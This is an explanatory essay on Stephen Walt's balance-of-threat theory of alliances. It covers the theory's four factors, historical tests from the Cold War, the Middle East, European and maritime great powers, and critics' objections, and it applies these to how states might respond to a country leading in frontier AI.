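# Balance-of-threat theory and the states that lead in frontier AI

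## What does balance-of-threat theory say?

Balance-of-threat theory holds that states choose allies to counter whichever state threatens them most, even if another state is more powerful. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, set it out in a 1985 article and a 1987 book. He judges how threatening a state is by its overall power, its nearness, its ability to attack, and what others believe it intends to do. The theory belongs to realism, the school of international relations that treats states' concern for their own security as the main driver of world politics. It amends an older realist idea, the balance of power, which holds that states act against concentrations of power as such.

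### Why states look for allies

No government has authority over the world's states. A state that is invaded can appeal to the United Nations, but no police force is obliged to come. Scholars call this condition anarchy, a term that doesn't rule out law, trade or long stretches of peace. Since nobody else guarantees its safety, a state has to protect itself. According to Waltz (2000), it can do so through its own efforts and through alliances. Waltz, an American theorist, also wrote *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard modern statement of balance-of-power theory.

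A state balances when it offsets a dangerous state by building up its own strength (internal balancing) or by finding allies (external balancing). Before the First World War, Britain balanced internally by answering the growth of the German navy with more and better battleships, including the famous HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906. France and Russia balanced externally when they allied against Germany and its partners in 1894. Internal balancing is slow and expensive, while external balancing can be quick and cheap but depends on another government keeping its promise to help.

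A counter-coalition is a group of states that cooperate to offset or restrain a leading state. Its members may sign a military pact, but they can also coordinate their trade, technology or diplomacy.

Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means aligning with the source of danger. Waltz credits this use of the word to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. A state may bandwagon out of fear, hoping that a powerful neighbour will leave it alone if it submits, or out of greed. Mussolini brought Italy into the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already collapsing and siding with Germany seemed likely to bring spoils. Stalin had some of both motives for his 1939 pact with Hitler, which gave him a share of Poland and turned Hitler westward for a while.

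Many states neither balance against a threatening power nor bandwagon with it. They hedge, keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. Singapore, for example, lets American warships use its bases and trades more with China than with any other country.

How dangerous the world is depends heavily on whether states usually balance or bandwagon. If they usually bandwagon, Walt explains in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), each conquest brings the conqueror new followers, so empires are easy to build. They are also fragile, because a minor setback can set off a wave of desertions. If states usually balance, a conqueror meets more resistance the further it goes. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) compares a world where states usually bandwagon to a machine of interlocking wheels, in which a small local disturbance spreads through the whole. Where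 they usually balance, there are many separate systems that each correct themselves, and a prudent great power can stay out of most of them.

American officials in the Cold War mostly believed that threatened states tend to side with the power that threatens them. Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, warned that the structure of peace would crumble if others found America's pledge worthless. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt thought this fear was exaggerated and that basing policy on it was expensive. Aggressors have made the same mistake by expecting other states not to resist them. Hitler concluded after the Munich agreement of 1938 that the leaders of Britain and France were too timid to fight him. Napoleon assumed that Britain would not go to war with France without help.

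### Waltz's claim and Walt's amendment

Waltz held that states balance against power. In a passage that Walt quotes, Waltz wrote that secondary states, if free to choose, go to the weaker side, because "it is the stronger side that threatens them." The weaker side values a new member more and is less able to dominate it. Waltz added that the weaker coalition must be able to gather enough strength to deter an attack. The claim is attractive because applying it takes little information. One compares economies and armies, identifies the strongest side, and expects the other states to align against it.

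Walt objects that counting power often gives the wrong answer. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia held 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. By the end of the war, after Russia had left and the United States had joined, the coalition against Germany held 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. If states join the weaker side, it is odd that so many joined the stronger one.

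A defender of Waltz can partly reply that Germany was the strongest state in its neighbourhood, and that several neighbours who each fear the same country may well be stronger than it when combined. American entry is harder to explain this way, since Britain and France chose to ally with the United States even though its economy was larger than Germany's. Walt's explanation is that Germany was weaker than its enemies combined but more dangerous because of what it was doing, and that they all knew it. His explanation also helps to show why the wartime alliance stayed together after Germany and Japan had plainly lost. If states balanced only against power, it should have started to break up earlier.

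So Walt replaced power with threat. In his account, threat depends on four things: aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. If two states are equally powerful but one seems more aggressive, that one is more threatening, and others will align against it. He doesn't give a formula or weights for combining the four. He concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but replies that the balance of power is too. Critics have not been satisfied with this, but the idea is clear enough to work with.

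### The four factors

**Aggregate power** is a state's total resources, including its population, economy, technology and armed forces. The more a state has, the more harm it could do, whatever its present policy. Walt keeps this part of Waltz's theory. In *American Primacy*, Walt (2002) argues that the United States entered both world wars to stop Germany from dominating Europe, because a country that controlled the whole continent would have been free to turn its attention across the Atlantic. But aggregate power also lets a state reward its friends, so it can attract other states as well as frighten them.

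**Proximity** makes a given amount of power more threatening, because it is easier to send an army a short way than a long way. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Office had to explain why the British press worried about German warships but paid little attention to Brazil's. It answered that Germany was close and Brazil was not. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, already advised a king to regard the ruler on his border as an enemy and the ruler on the far side of that enemy as a friend. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, especially borders, but that is a separate effect from being easier to reach.

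**Offensive capability** is the ability to threaten another state's territory or its sovereignty (its control over its own government) at an acceptable cost. A rich and populous country may have very little of it if its forces are immobile or its neighbours are well fortified. The German navy is again an example. Admiral Tirpitz built a battle fleet on the theory that it would make Britain too cautious to fight Germany. In February 1914 the German foreign minister, Jagow, was still telling his ambassador in London that the fleet had not been built in vain and that Britain would probably stay out of a European war. But the British saw the fleet as a weapon for attacking Britain. They outbuilt it, drew closer to France and Russia, and went to war with Germany that August.

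A neighbour's offensive strength can, however, discourage a small country from balancing. King Leopold of Belgium defended his country's neutrality by arguing that even prompt help from an ally would arrive only after the invader had struck. Walt accepts this logic and expects that when attack is easy, great powers will balance harder and weak states will give in more often, leaving few neutrals.

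**Perceived intentions** are what other states believe a state means to do with its power. Walt writes "perceived" because a government acts on what it believes about its neighbours, and it may be mistaken. A state with a bad enough reputation can be seen as a threat even if it is weak in nearly every other respect. Libya in the 1980s was a thinly populated country with a modest army, but its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had convinced much of the world that he was dangerous. The United States and France both used force against Libya, and many other states imposed economic sanctions.

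An aggressor's intentions also determine whether giving in is worthwhile, because a state gains nothing by submitting if it will be conquered anyway. When Germany demanded passage through Belgium in August 1914, one Belgian minister argued for resistance because he thought a victorious Germany would annex the country whatever Belgium did.

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when that war began, gave the clearest statement of what good intentions can do. He wrote in his memoirs that Britain had no objection in principle to one group of states predominating in Europe, if the arrangement seemed stable and peaceful. By his account, Britain moved to balance against the dominant power only when it turned aggressive, and then by instinct more than by policy. A politician's memoirs are not neutral evidence of his motives, but if Grey was right, great powers will sometimes tolerate a strong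 neighbour because of how it behaves, a possibility that a simple count of power leaves out.

### Why balancing is usually the safer choice

*Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (Walt 1985) gives two main reasons why states ally against a dominant power. The more important is survival. A state that lets a would-be hegemon (a state able to dominate the others) grow too strong may lose its chance to stop it. Allying with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence." That power may be kind today, but its government can change, and by then its junior partner will have given up the means to resist. A state is safer allying with states that cannot dominate it.

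The other reason is that a state has more influence if it joins the more vulnerable side, which needs new members more. It would add little to the stronger side, so it would have little bargaining power there.

According to a summary of Walt's book on the study site Wikisum, members of a balancing alliance can trust each other to keep their promises out of self-interest, because they are all there to protect themselves. In a bandwagoning alliance, the strong partner has to convince the weak one that it will not turn on it later. Words will not be enough for this, so the strong partner would have to make some sacrifice.

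None of this helps a state that cannot balance. Small states contribute little to either side, so their choice rarely changes who wins, but they suffer badly if they choose the loser. It therefore makes sense for them to pick the likely winner. Finland, which had a long border with the Soviet Union, accommodated Moscow after 1944. Urho Kekkonen, its president for about 25 years, argued that an alliance with another great power would leave the Finns guarding the Russian border, first in line for invasion and with no say over war and peace.

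A state with no available allies may also give in to a threat it would otherwise resist. Rome stayed dominant for so long partly because its enemies found it hard to coordinate. In Renaissance Europe, the spread of permanent diplomacy made it much easier to organise against any state that sought similar dominance. States that balance in peacetime may switch to the winning side once a war looks decided. Romania and Bulgaria joined Nazi Germany early in the Second World War and abandoned it when the Allies were winning.

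Walt regards these as exceptions and thinks balancing is far more common, a conclusion he drew largely from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. In an interview on The International Security Podcast, he pointed out that almost all the states that have tried to dominate their regions failed, including France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany twice.

### The Cold War coalition

Walt's main example is the Cold War, which Waltz's theory ought to handle best because there were only two great powers to compare. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. The United States also had a far superior navy and air force and a clear lead in atomic weapons that it could deliver. Walt writes that it stayed ahead for most and perhaps all of the Cold War.

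If states flock to the weaker side, Western Europe and Japan should have leaned towards Moscow. Waltz's proviso does not change this prediction, because Western Europe's industry and the Soviet army together would surely have been strong enough to deter an attack. Instead, nearly all of the rich countries sided with the United States. By the 1980s, according to Walt's figures, the American coalition had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one and nearly twice the population. It spent about 15% more on defence each year and had roughly as many men under arms. China's move towards the West, the largest shift since 1950, had increased the imbalance.

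Take the factors in turn. Aggregate power pointed at the United States, and on its own it gets the outcome backwards.

Proximity made the Soviet Union more threatening than the United States. The Soviet Union bordered Norway, Turkey, Iran and China, and it had troops stationed in the middle of Germany. The United States was an ocean away from all these countries.

Offensive capability also mostly made the Soviet Union the greater threat, though this is the weakest step in the explanation. The Soviet Union could not project power around the globe as the United States could, and its forces matched America's only in Europe, but an attack on Western Europe would have come there. In 1950, however, the United States was the country best able to destroy foreign cities. The factor clearly counts against Moscow only if "offensive capability" means the ability to invade and hold territory, as Walt's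 definition encourages.

Intentions also mattered. After the war the Soviet Union pressured Turkey and Norway, and it kept troops in northern Iran after the British and Americans had withdrawn theirs, while the United States was helping to rebuild Europe and Japan. The Shah of Iran told President Truman in 1949 that his country would fight the Russians with or without American help, which suggests that he did not side with the West because of its strength.

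This explains the pattern well, and it also explains some of the exceptions, because how threatening a superpower is depends on where a state is located. Cuba is about 90 miles from Florida, and in 1961 the United States sponsored an invasion of it. The United States was the near and hostile superpower for Cuba, so Cuba allied with the more distant Soviet Union.

But distance, the balance of land forces and Soviet conduct all pushed Western Europe toward the United States, so we cannot tell from this case whether good intentions alone would have been enough. That matters for any state that hopes others will accept its power because it means well. Nobody knows how France would have reacted to an equally well-behaved country across the Rhine with 40% of the world's output and most of its atomic weapons.

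### What it means to lead in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the systems that qualify change from year to year. Older AI programs mostly did one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces, but a single frontier system can write software, prove theorems, summarise intelligence reports and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

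An AI leader is a state whose companies or agencies hold the strongest of these systems and the means to use them at scale, mainly very large numbers of advanced chips and the electricity to run them. A country with one excellent system but hardly any chips would not qualify. Private companies own most of the systems, so they add to a state's power only as far as its government can buy, direct or commandeer them. This limit may not do much to reassure a foreign government judging the threat from outside.

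At the end of 2026 the United States leads in AI, with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China is second. That order could change, but the two countries' strategic positions differ. The United States has oceans on both sides and many allies from the Cold War. China has many neighbours, several of which already cooperate with the United States against it. In *Hedging on Hegemony*, Walt (2025) expects a Chinese attempt to dominate Asia to fail and advises Washington to help China's neighbours balance against it.

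Walt's theory raises two questions about a lead in frontier AI. The first is which of his factors the lead increases. If AI only makes a country richer, that is a familiar advantage, and in 1950 the United States was far ahead and still had most of the other rich countries on its side. If AI also makes attack easier or distance less important, the leader loses much of what made American power tolerable. The second question is whether benign intentions can offset the threat the lead adds. A government that accepts a leader's good faith is relying on the leader to stay benevolent, which Walt warned against in 1985, and it has to decide how much it could still do if the leader did not.

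## Has the theory explained real alliances?

The Cold War fits Walt's theory, but it is weak evidence for the theory because Walt used that case to introduce it. Better tests come from other regions and centuries and from cases his critics picked, and their results are mixed. States often ally against a nearby country that could invade them, but less reliably when that country can offer them a share of its conquests. Great powers have combined against the leading sea power much less often. Outside modern Europe, balancing has often failed.

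### The Middle East from 1955 to 1979

The main evidence in Walt's 1987 book comes from the Middle East. The region made a good test because governments there changed partners often, giving him many decisions to examine. Pan-Arab ideology and superpower money were also plentiful, so he could check whether they explained alliances better than threats did. Walt defined an alliance as any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between two or more states. This includes many relationships that a list of treaties would miss, such as the one between the United States and Israel, which have never signed a mutual defence treaty.

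Stephen Walt studied about three dozen alliances, involving more than eighty decisions by individual governments. For each decision, he used the diplomatic history to identify the country the government feared most. He called the decision balancing if the government sided against that country and bandwagoning if it sided with it. Balancing was far more common.

Middle Eastern governments worried mostly about each other and cared little about which superpower was ahead. Egypt turned to the Soviet bloc for weapons in 1955 because it was worried about Israel and Iraq, not about the global balance of power. When Egypt sent troops into Yemen's civil war in 1962, Saudi Arabia and Jordan together backed the other side, although their ruling families were old rivals. This pattern is what one would expect if power is more threatening when it is nearby.

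Walt also found that economic and military aid had little effect by itself on which states became allies. For example, the Soviet Union rebuilt the Egyptian army after its defeat in 1967, but President Sadat expelled the Soviet military advisers in 1972, and Egypt was an American partner by the end of the decade.

The study's weak point is that Walt had to judge what each government feared. For example, Egypt's President Nasser had spent years encouraging Jordanians to overthrow King Hussein, but on 30 May 1967, six days before the war with Israel, Hussein flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact with him. Hussein was balancing if he mainly feared Israel, but bandwagoning if he mainly feared Nasser and the crowds Nasser could raise in Jordan's cities. Both readings are reasonable. The eighty-odd decisions also provide less evidence than eighty independent ones would, because the same handful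 of governments made them, often in response to the same few wars.

### Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan

In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt studied four countries farther east that each bordered a strong and hostile state. He wanted to know whether such countries give in to that neighbor when American support looks doubtful, as officials in Washington feared they would.

Iran in 1946 comes close to an experimental test of the theory. Soviet troops were still in the north when the year began, and two breakaway republics, one Azerbaijani and one Kurdish, had appeared there. The Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation. He negotiated in Moscow, agreed to an oil concession, and brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. The concession was less generous than it looked, because parliament had to ratify it and Qavam argued that Iran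 could not elect a parliament while Soviet troops remained on its soil.

By late September Qavam had concluded that conciliation wasn't working. He and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador, George Allen, what help they could expect, and Allen answered cautiously. Early in October Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote that responsibility for Iran's independence lay mainly with Iran's own government. On 17 October the Shah ordered Qavam to throw the communists out of the cabinet. Eleven days later Washington announced a sale of several million dollars' worth of military equipment, and in December the Iranian army retook the north.

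Walt takes this as evidence that a threatened state will resist even without a firm promise of help. Several historians disagree. Allen was pressing Qavam to act against the Tudeh from 11 October, and they think this pressure was decisive. Walt answers that Qavam was already planning the change in September, before Allen had any authority to encourage him. The sequence seems to favour Walt, though Qavam could surely have guessed that the Americans would welcome the change.

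Turkey also resisted early. In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed it to put bases there, and Turkey declared that it would fight even if it had to fight alone. Britain and France at first rejected Turkey's application to NATO, arguing that it was not a European country. Turkey was admitted after sending troops to Korea.

India is a better test because both its main threat and its partners changed. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, had built his foreign policy on non-alignment. In 1962 China attacked across the Himalayas, and India begged the United States to intervene. China withdrew before the Americans had to decide. India then took weapons from both superpowers. Moscow supplied about $130 million worth between 1962 and May 1964, and Washington about $92 million worth between 1962 and 1965. The Soviet Union was a useful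 friend because it had fallen out with China. Pakistan, which mainly feared India, had allied with the United States in the 1950s and now moved closer to China, its enemy's enemy, much as the *Arthashastra* recommends.

The worst fit is Iran after the revolution of 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini denounced both superpowers as "Satans" and would ally with neither, despite a long Soviet border and a war with Iraq. Walt expected the revolution's fervour to fade, after which the nearness of the Soviet Union should push Iran back towards at least amicable relations with Washington. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so we never found out whether its nearness would have had that effect. Iran and the United States have remained enemies.

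### Great powers on land and at sea

Walt's cases cover a few decades in two neighbouring regions. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), the American political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of alliances among the great powers and asked how often the others combined against the leader.

In 2005, Levy and Thompson studied only Europe, using data that began in 1495. In Europe the leader is the state with the strongest land forces, such as France under Louis XIV. The other great powers tended to form coalitions against the leader, but only once it held about a third of the great powers' total military strength and looked capable of dominating the continent. Levy and Thompson found no consistent tendency to balance against weaker leaders.

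The 2010 article also examined the wider world of oceans and long-distance trade, where the leader is the state with the strongest navy. Coalitions against this leader were much rarer. When sea power became more concentrated in one state, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leader more often than against it. If states resisted power as such, we would expect the opposite.

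Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and replace a government, which a navy mostly cannot do. The states that lead at sea also tend to lead in trade. They want access to markets more than they want their rivals' land, and they keep small armies. Other governments may resent the terms of trade, but less than they would resent an invasion. Many also find the sea power useful as a source of trade or as an ally against a strong neighbour.

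The British writer Norman Angell had made the point in 1915, when he asked why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism". He answered that British sea power did not encroach on other people's social and political freedom. Indians under British rule might have disagreed, but the claim is only about how great powers treat each other.

Sea powers sometimes provoke coalitions. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Netherlands all went to war with Britain, which had no major ally. All three had overseas trade and colonies to protect, and Levy and Thompson say that maritime powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. So a state's response to a leading sea power depends partly on its own position. A continental state with a dangerous neighbour may welcome a distant navy, while a rival trading state will see a competitor.

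In a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson, the international security scholar David Blagden questioned whether naval strength is really what leads other states to tolerate sea powers. Britain and the United States are both hard to reach by land. An island needs a navy and can manage with a small army, so naval strength and a protected position usually come together. Other states may tolerate such powers because the water around them makes it harder for them to invade others, as well as harder for others to invade them. Levy and Thompson replied that a state's strategic orientation matters most, meaning whether it puts its resources into trade and the sea or into conquering territory.

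Two historical cases help to separate these explanations. The Netherlands was the leading sea power in the seventeenth century but was not an island. Imperial Japan was an island with a strong navy, but it conquered a large part of Asia and ended up at war with China, the United States and Britain at once. Neither its navy nor its position as an island made it look harmless, which supports Levy and Thompson's reply.

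We can't conclude much from two or three cases, however. According to *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion* (2022), nobody had yet distinguished the ways an island position might help a great power, or combined them into a single theory. Scholars have usually treated surrounding water as a limit on expansion, but if it also reduces other states' resistance, it may make expansion easier, at least by means short of conquest.

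Other governments' response to a lead in AI is likely to depend on whether it seems to them more like a strong navy or a strong army. If the leader mostly sells services and dominates markets, it most resembles Levy and Thompson's sea powers. If it can disable or replace other governments, it has the power that made land empires frightening, and its oceans and good trade relations may not keep other states from allying against it.

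### States that joined the winning side

Randall Schweller thinks Walt's method biased his results. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, he points out that Walt defines both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to a serious outside threat, and then examines only states that faced one. Schweller borrows an image from Arnold Wolfers, an older realist, who observed that nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exit. That doesn't tell us how people choose where to go when there is no fire. Many states that face no threat also choose sides, and they often join the side that looks likely to win because they want something from it.

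Schweller's examples go back to the Renaissance. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV offered rewards to almost all the powers that had previously opposed him. Charles II of England got a subsidy of £225,000 a year and a promise of territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden, until recently an ally of the Dutch, joined France. The Austrian emperor signed a neutrality agreement. When the war ended in 1679, Louis was strong enough to dictate the peace.

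Napoleon also won allies by offering them gains. He enlarged Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states at the expense of their tiny neighbours, and they joined him willingly. After beating the Russian army at Friedland in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander a better frontier, Finland and control over European Turkey, and Alexander accepted. When Austria fought France again two years later, Alexander passed up the chance to hold the balance between them, and France won.

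In 1813 Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain finally united to defeat Napoleon, which looks like classic balancing. Schweller argues that they would never have united if Napoleon had not kept attacking his own allies and neutral states. He says Hitler made the same mistake by attacking the Soviet Union and then declaring war on the United States, when both would have preferred to be left alone.

I think this evidence weakens Walt's theory less than Schweller suggests, because it supports the idea that conduct matters more than power. France was close to its strongest in 1807, when it had many allies. By 1813 it was weaker, but it had also shown other states that they gained little from its friendship. The evidence does undercut the belief that an aggressor automatically meets resistance. Louis and Napoleon both recruited many of the states that should have been resisting them, and an AI leader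 would also have attractive things to offer, such as access to its best systems.

Schweller believes that bandwagoning is more common than Walt thinks, since it usually requires little sacrifice and balancing requires a great deal. He doesn't count cases, though, so he can show that bandwagoning for gain happens but not how often. He also concedes that no critic had surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia as thoroughly as Walt had.

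Robert Kaufman, another critic, thought the theory failed what should have been its easiest test, the response to Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Germany was powerful, close to its victims and rearming quickly, and its leader had given ample warning of his aims. Britain and France still responded slowly, which Kaufman blames on democratic politics. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement, and that the democracies responded vigorously after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. Walt is right about the timing, but he excuses slow governments because they hadn't yet recognised the threat, which makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

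Stalin misjudged the German threat more badly. In 1940 the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, told him that German expansion endangered both their countries and proposed working together to restore the European balance of power. Stalin said that he saw no danger of Germany engulfing Europe, and that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the following June.

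The historian Paul Schroeder made the broadest criticism in 1994, arguing that balancing is not the usual response to danger. On his reading of European history, states have more often hidden from danger, joined the stronger side, or tried to "transcend" the problem by agreeing on common rules. Prussia hid from revolutionary France by making peace in 1795 and staying neutral for about a decade. Austria, Prussia, Russia and Spain all allied with Napoleon at some point, and Britain was the only major power that never did.

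Some of those alliances were hardly voluntary. After 1807 Napoleon took a third of Prussia's territory and left French garrisons in the rest until Prussia paid an indemnity, whose size he could set as he liked. How well the theory fits also depends on the end date chosen, because states were bandwagoning in 1807 but had formed a great coalition against Napoleon by 1813. Walt can fairly say that Europe did stop Napoleon, but it took more than twenty years of war from the first coalition to the last, and small states could not count on surviving that long.

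### Systems that ended in one empire

Modern Europe may also be unrepresentative. Several states tried to conquer the whole continent, and none managed to keep it. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Stuart Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from other places and periods, including Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the warring states of ancient China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia under Chinese leadership. These systems repeatedly came to be dominated by one state.

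Kaufman and colleagues offer several reasons why balancing fails. Resistance is a heavy burden, and a state that leaves it to others still gets much of the benefit. Governments are often unsure which rival is the real danger until it's too late. There may be more than one would-be conqueror, and weakening one helps another. An ambitious state can exploit these problems by offering its potential opponents separate deals.

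Separate deals can work well, as they did for Qin, the state that unified China. One of its ministers advised his king to befriend distant states while attacking near ones. Qi, on the far side of China from Qin, mostly stood aside as Qin destroyed the other states. In 221 BCE only Qi was left, and it surrendered.

This evidence does not directly test Walt's theory. The three editors say they are testing whether states combine against the most powerful member of their system, regardless of which state each fears most. If a country allies with a rising empire against a local rival, they call that bandwagoning, but Walt could call it balancing, because the local rival may well be the greater threat.

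States can behave as Walt predicts and still end up dominated by another state. In about 201 BCE Pergamon and Rhodes, two Greek states in the Aegean, appealed to Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Philip was near and aggressive, while Rome was far away and seemed to have no ambitions in Greece. Rome defeated Philip, and within about sixty years it had destroyed Corinth and ruled mainland Greece. Balancing against the nearest threat is sensible for each state, but it does not always prevent one state from dominating them all. Anyone who welcomes a distant AI leader as protection against a dangerous neighbour is taking a similar risk.

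The German historian Ludwig Dehio thought Europe escaped domination by a single state because new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept arriving from its edges to restore the balance. If he was right, the European record is a poor guide to the present, because the system now covers the whole planet and no new power can arrive from outside it.

This evidence counts more heavily against balance-of-power theory than against Walt's amendment to it. Nexon (2009), in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that the theory's stronger versions are inconsistent with the accumulated evidence. He thought a weak version might still hold, in which states feel the pressures Waltz described but a balance does not necessarily result.

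### The missing coalition after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was left with no rival of similar strength. Waltz expected other states to start balancing against it, and some of their leaders talked as if they would. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles instead of one. But France did not form an alliance against the Americans, and in 2009 it rejoined NATO's military command, which it had left in 1966.

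Some scholars replied that states were practising "soft balancing", which means using diplomacy and other measures short of a military alliance to restrain the leader. Examples include France, Germany and Russia trying to deny the United States approval for invading Iraq in 2003, and the Turkish parliament refusing that March to let American troops attack from Turkey. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that this is just ordinary diplomatic friction, which seems right to me. Governments obstructed each other's policies long before 1991 without anyone calling it balancing.

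Walt's explanation is that most states didn't see the United States as a serious threat. It was an ocean away from the other major powers and had no wish to conquer them, and many of them had a neighbour they feared more. In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Walt predicted that states were unlikely to form a military coalition against the single leading power unless it began a major effort to expand. Weak states would instead seek its help against local enemies.

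Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), put more weight on raw power, arguing that the American lead was too large for anyone to balance against. A coalition must be strong enough to have a chance, and its members must trust each other and accept years of expense and risk before it succeeds. In the mid-2000s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. A country that began to challenge the United States would also have alarmed its own neighbours long before it worried Washington. On this view, more power produces less resistance once a state's lead passes a certain threshold, and the leader's safety does not depend on its good behaviour.

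The two explanations are compatible, and Walt accepts that a single dominant power makes joint action against it harder. But if Walt is right, an American government that became aggressive would lose its allies, whereas Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation implies that it could be quite aggressive and still keep them.

To tell whether American strength or a lack of threat kept states from balancing against the United States, we can look at states that had the means to balance. In the 2000s the European Union's combined economy was about as large as the American one. Most European governments cut defence spending after the Cold War, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic worked hard to join an American-led alliance. Governments that feared the United States but thought resistance hopeless might still have kept up their armies, or at least avoided becoming more dependent on it. I find it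 difficult to explain these choices by American strength alone, which would give states a reason to keep quiet but not to ask for American troops.

Washington did threaten Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which were all far weaker than the United States. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after the invasion of Iraq, and Iran supported armed groups across its region and expanded its uranium enrichment. If only strength mattered, these states should have been the first to give up. They could not build a coalition, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect, but fear made them balance in whatever ways they could, which fits Walt's theory.

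China's economy grew from about an eighth the size of America's in 2000 to about two-thirds by the mid-2020s, at market exchange rates. China also built a large navy and moved closer to Russia. It may have done so because it was finally strong enough to act, or because it felt more threatened by American alliances and warships in its neighbourhood. Its strength and the threat it perceived both changed over the same years, so its behaviour doesn't separate the two explanations. Japan, Australia and the Philippines are more informative. They could have distanced themselves from Washington as the American lead shrank, but they strengthened their military ties with it instead, apparently because China was near.

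Government archives could eventually provide better evidence. If French or German officials considered an alliance against the United States in the 1990s and dropped it as hopeless, that would support Brooks and Wohlforth. If the idea hardly came up because nobody feared an American attack, that would support Walt. A period in which American intentions appeared to change much faster than American power would also be useful evidence. Washington's treatment of its allies changed that quickly in 2025 and 2026, so the allies' reactions are a better test than most events of the previous thirty years.

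## Is "threat" defined tightly enough to be tested?

Deciding whether King Hussein was balancing or bandwagoning in 1967 requires first deciding whom he feared. Critics of balance-of-threat theory think this difficulty affects the whole theory, because Walt defined "threat" so loosely that a capable historian could fit it to almost any alliance. If the critics are right, the theory is little help in predicting how other states will respond to an AI leader, because it would fit equally well whether those states united against the leader or sided with it.

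### Four factors and no weights

Walt gave no weights or formula for his four factors, and he conceded in his 1987 book that nobody can determine in advance which of them will matter most in a given case. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) apply this concession to the Cold War, where geography and intentions reverse the prediction that power alone would give. They ask how anyone could judge, without weights, whether the case confirms the theory. If Western Europe had sided with Moscow, a theorist could have explained that with the same four factors by stressing American wealth and bombers.

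The example is less damaging to balance-of-threat theory than it looks. Every factor except power made Moscow the greater threat, so an analyst would get the wrong answer only by giving power nearly all the weight, as Waltz's balance-of-power theory does.

The lack of weights for the factors matters when some indicate a greater threat and others don't. A lead in frontier AI could easily have this effect, since it would raise the leader's power and perhaps its ability to attack, without bringing it closer to other states or making its government more hostile.

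### Working out what a government feared

Perceived intentions are harder to measure than the other three factors. Economic output appears in statistics and distance appears on a map, but a belief about another government's plans exists in the minds of a few officials. Historians usually already know which side those officials joined, so they may be tempted to infer the belief from the alliance, reasoning that officials who allied against Germany must have feared it. That explanation can't be tested, because the only evidence of the fear is the alliance it is meant to explain.

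Walt used the diplomatic record, not just the outcome of each case, to judge what governments had feared, but he already knew the outcomes when he made those judgments.

William Wohlforth argued about a similar problem with Legro and Moravcsik in a published exchange of letters. He had claimed that leaders' assessments of power are a better guide to real power than the statistics political scientists use. Legro and Moravcsik asked how anyone could know this without an accurate measure of real power, except by "inferring backward from outcomes." Wohlforth replied, correctly, that theories about states' preferences or beliefs have measurement problems just as bad, but that only means Walt's rivals need better evidence too.

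Offensive capability is also less well defined than it sounds. In *The Power of Power Politics*, John Vasquez, an American critic of realism, discusses two scholars who argued that states were slow to resist Hitler because they believed the defence had the advantage. He replies that the French general staff feared in 1938 that Germany would wipe out its air force within days, and that the British feared a knockout blow from the air. So the same governments could trust the defence on land while fearing attack from the air. In 1914 most general staffs believed in attack, and trench warfare soon proved them wrong. Someone scoring "offensive capability" for those years has to choose a weapon and a theatre, and decide whether to score actual capability or what people believed it to be. Vasquez adds that historians who know a great war is coming are liable to read it into the years before.

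### Amendment or rescue?

In 1997 Vasquez made his best-known charge, that realists like Walt have protected their school from refutation. He used a standard from Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of science. Lakatos accepted that scientists patch their theories when observations contradict them, but he thought a good patch should also predict something new instead of only explaining away the awkward observation. For example, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations put it.

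Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argues that research on balancing is degenerative. The theory keeps changing, its defenders won't say which version would refute realism if it failed, they keep adding propositions to explain away flaws, and strong findings are scarce.

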